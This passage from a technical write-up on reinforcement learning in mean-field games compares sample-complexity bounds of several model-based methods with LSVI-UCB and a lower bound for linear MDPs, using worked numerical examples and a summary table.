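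Agents must also agree on which optimal policy to follow. Suppose the team's penalty is the distance from the fraction of agents at location 1 to the nearer of two targets, ½ and 1. If half the agents pursue each target, three quarters end up at location 1 and the team incurs a penalty of ¼ at every step.

### Comparison with d√(H³K)

None of these results matches d√(H³K), and none is a regret bound, so the fair comparison is with the corresponding sample complexity, d²H³/ε². As with Markov games, this sample complexity is a lower bound for any model that includes all linear MDPs, because when the population has no effect, an equilibrium is one agent's optimal policy.

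We can also compare the bounds directly on the hard problems behind that lower bound. These problems differ only in about dH unknown signs, so log|𝓜| is of order dH. Allowing rewards of up to 1 per step multiplies both bounds of Huang and coauthors by H². If the population has no effect, the 2023 bound becomes d²H⁸/ε², which has the right power of d but five extra powers of H, and the 2024 bound becomes d⁴H¹²/ε². For d = H = 10 and ε = 1, these are 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁶ episodes, against 10⁷ for LSVI-UCB and 10⁵ for the lower bound. The 2024 bound is smaller than the 2023 bound when the population has a strong effect over a long horizon. With L_T = 1 and a class of the same size, the two are about equal at H = 10, and at H = 20 the 2024 bound is smaller by a factor of about 75,000.

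| Work | Goal | Main requirements | Guarantee | Runnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | game or control | model class, Lipschitz dependence, central controller | polynomial in D, exponential in H without contraction | no |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | game | model class, Lipschitz dependence, central controller | H⁷D log³\|𝓜\|/ε² | only as a heuristic |
| Zhang and colleagues | game | known φ and ψ, contraction, fast mixing | about 1/ε² samples, with problem-dependent constants | yes |
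| Bayraktar and Kara | control | features of the population, enough exploration | loss from misfit and finite N | yes, but planning in the learned model is a separate problem |

The two bounds based on a model class also lose the main advantage of the linear MDP. With infinitely many states and no restriction on the measures, log|𝓜| is infinite and neither bound gives a guarantee, while the bound for LSVI-UCB still holds. In 2023 Huang and colleagues argued for learning models here because a learner that estimates only values cannot infer the population, and so may misjudge the values. The 2024 paper lists learning with value functions alone and finding general conditions under which efficient algorithms exist as open directions.
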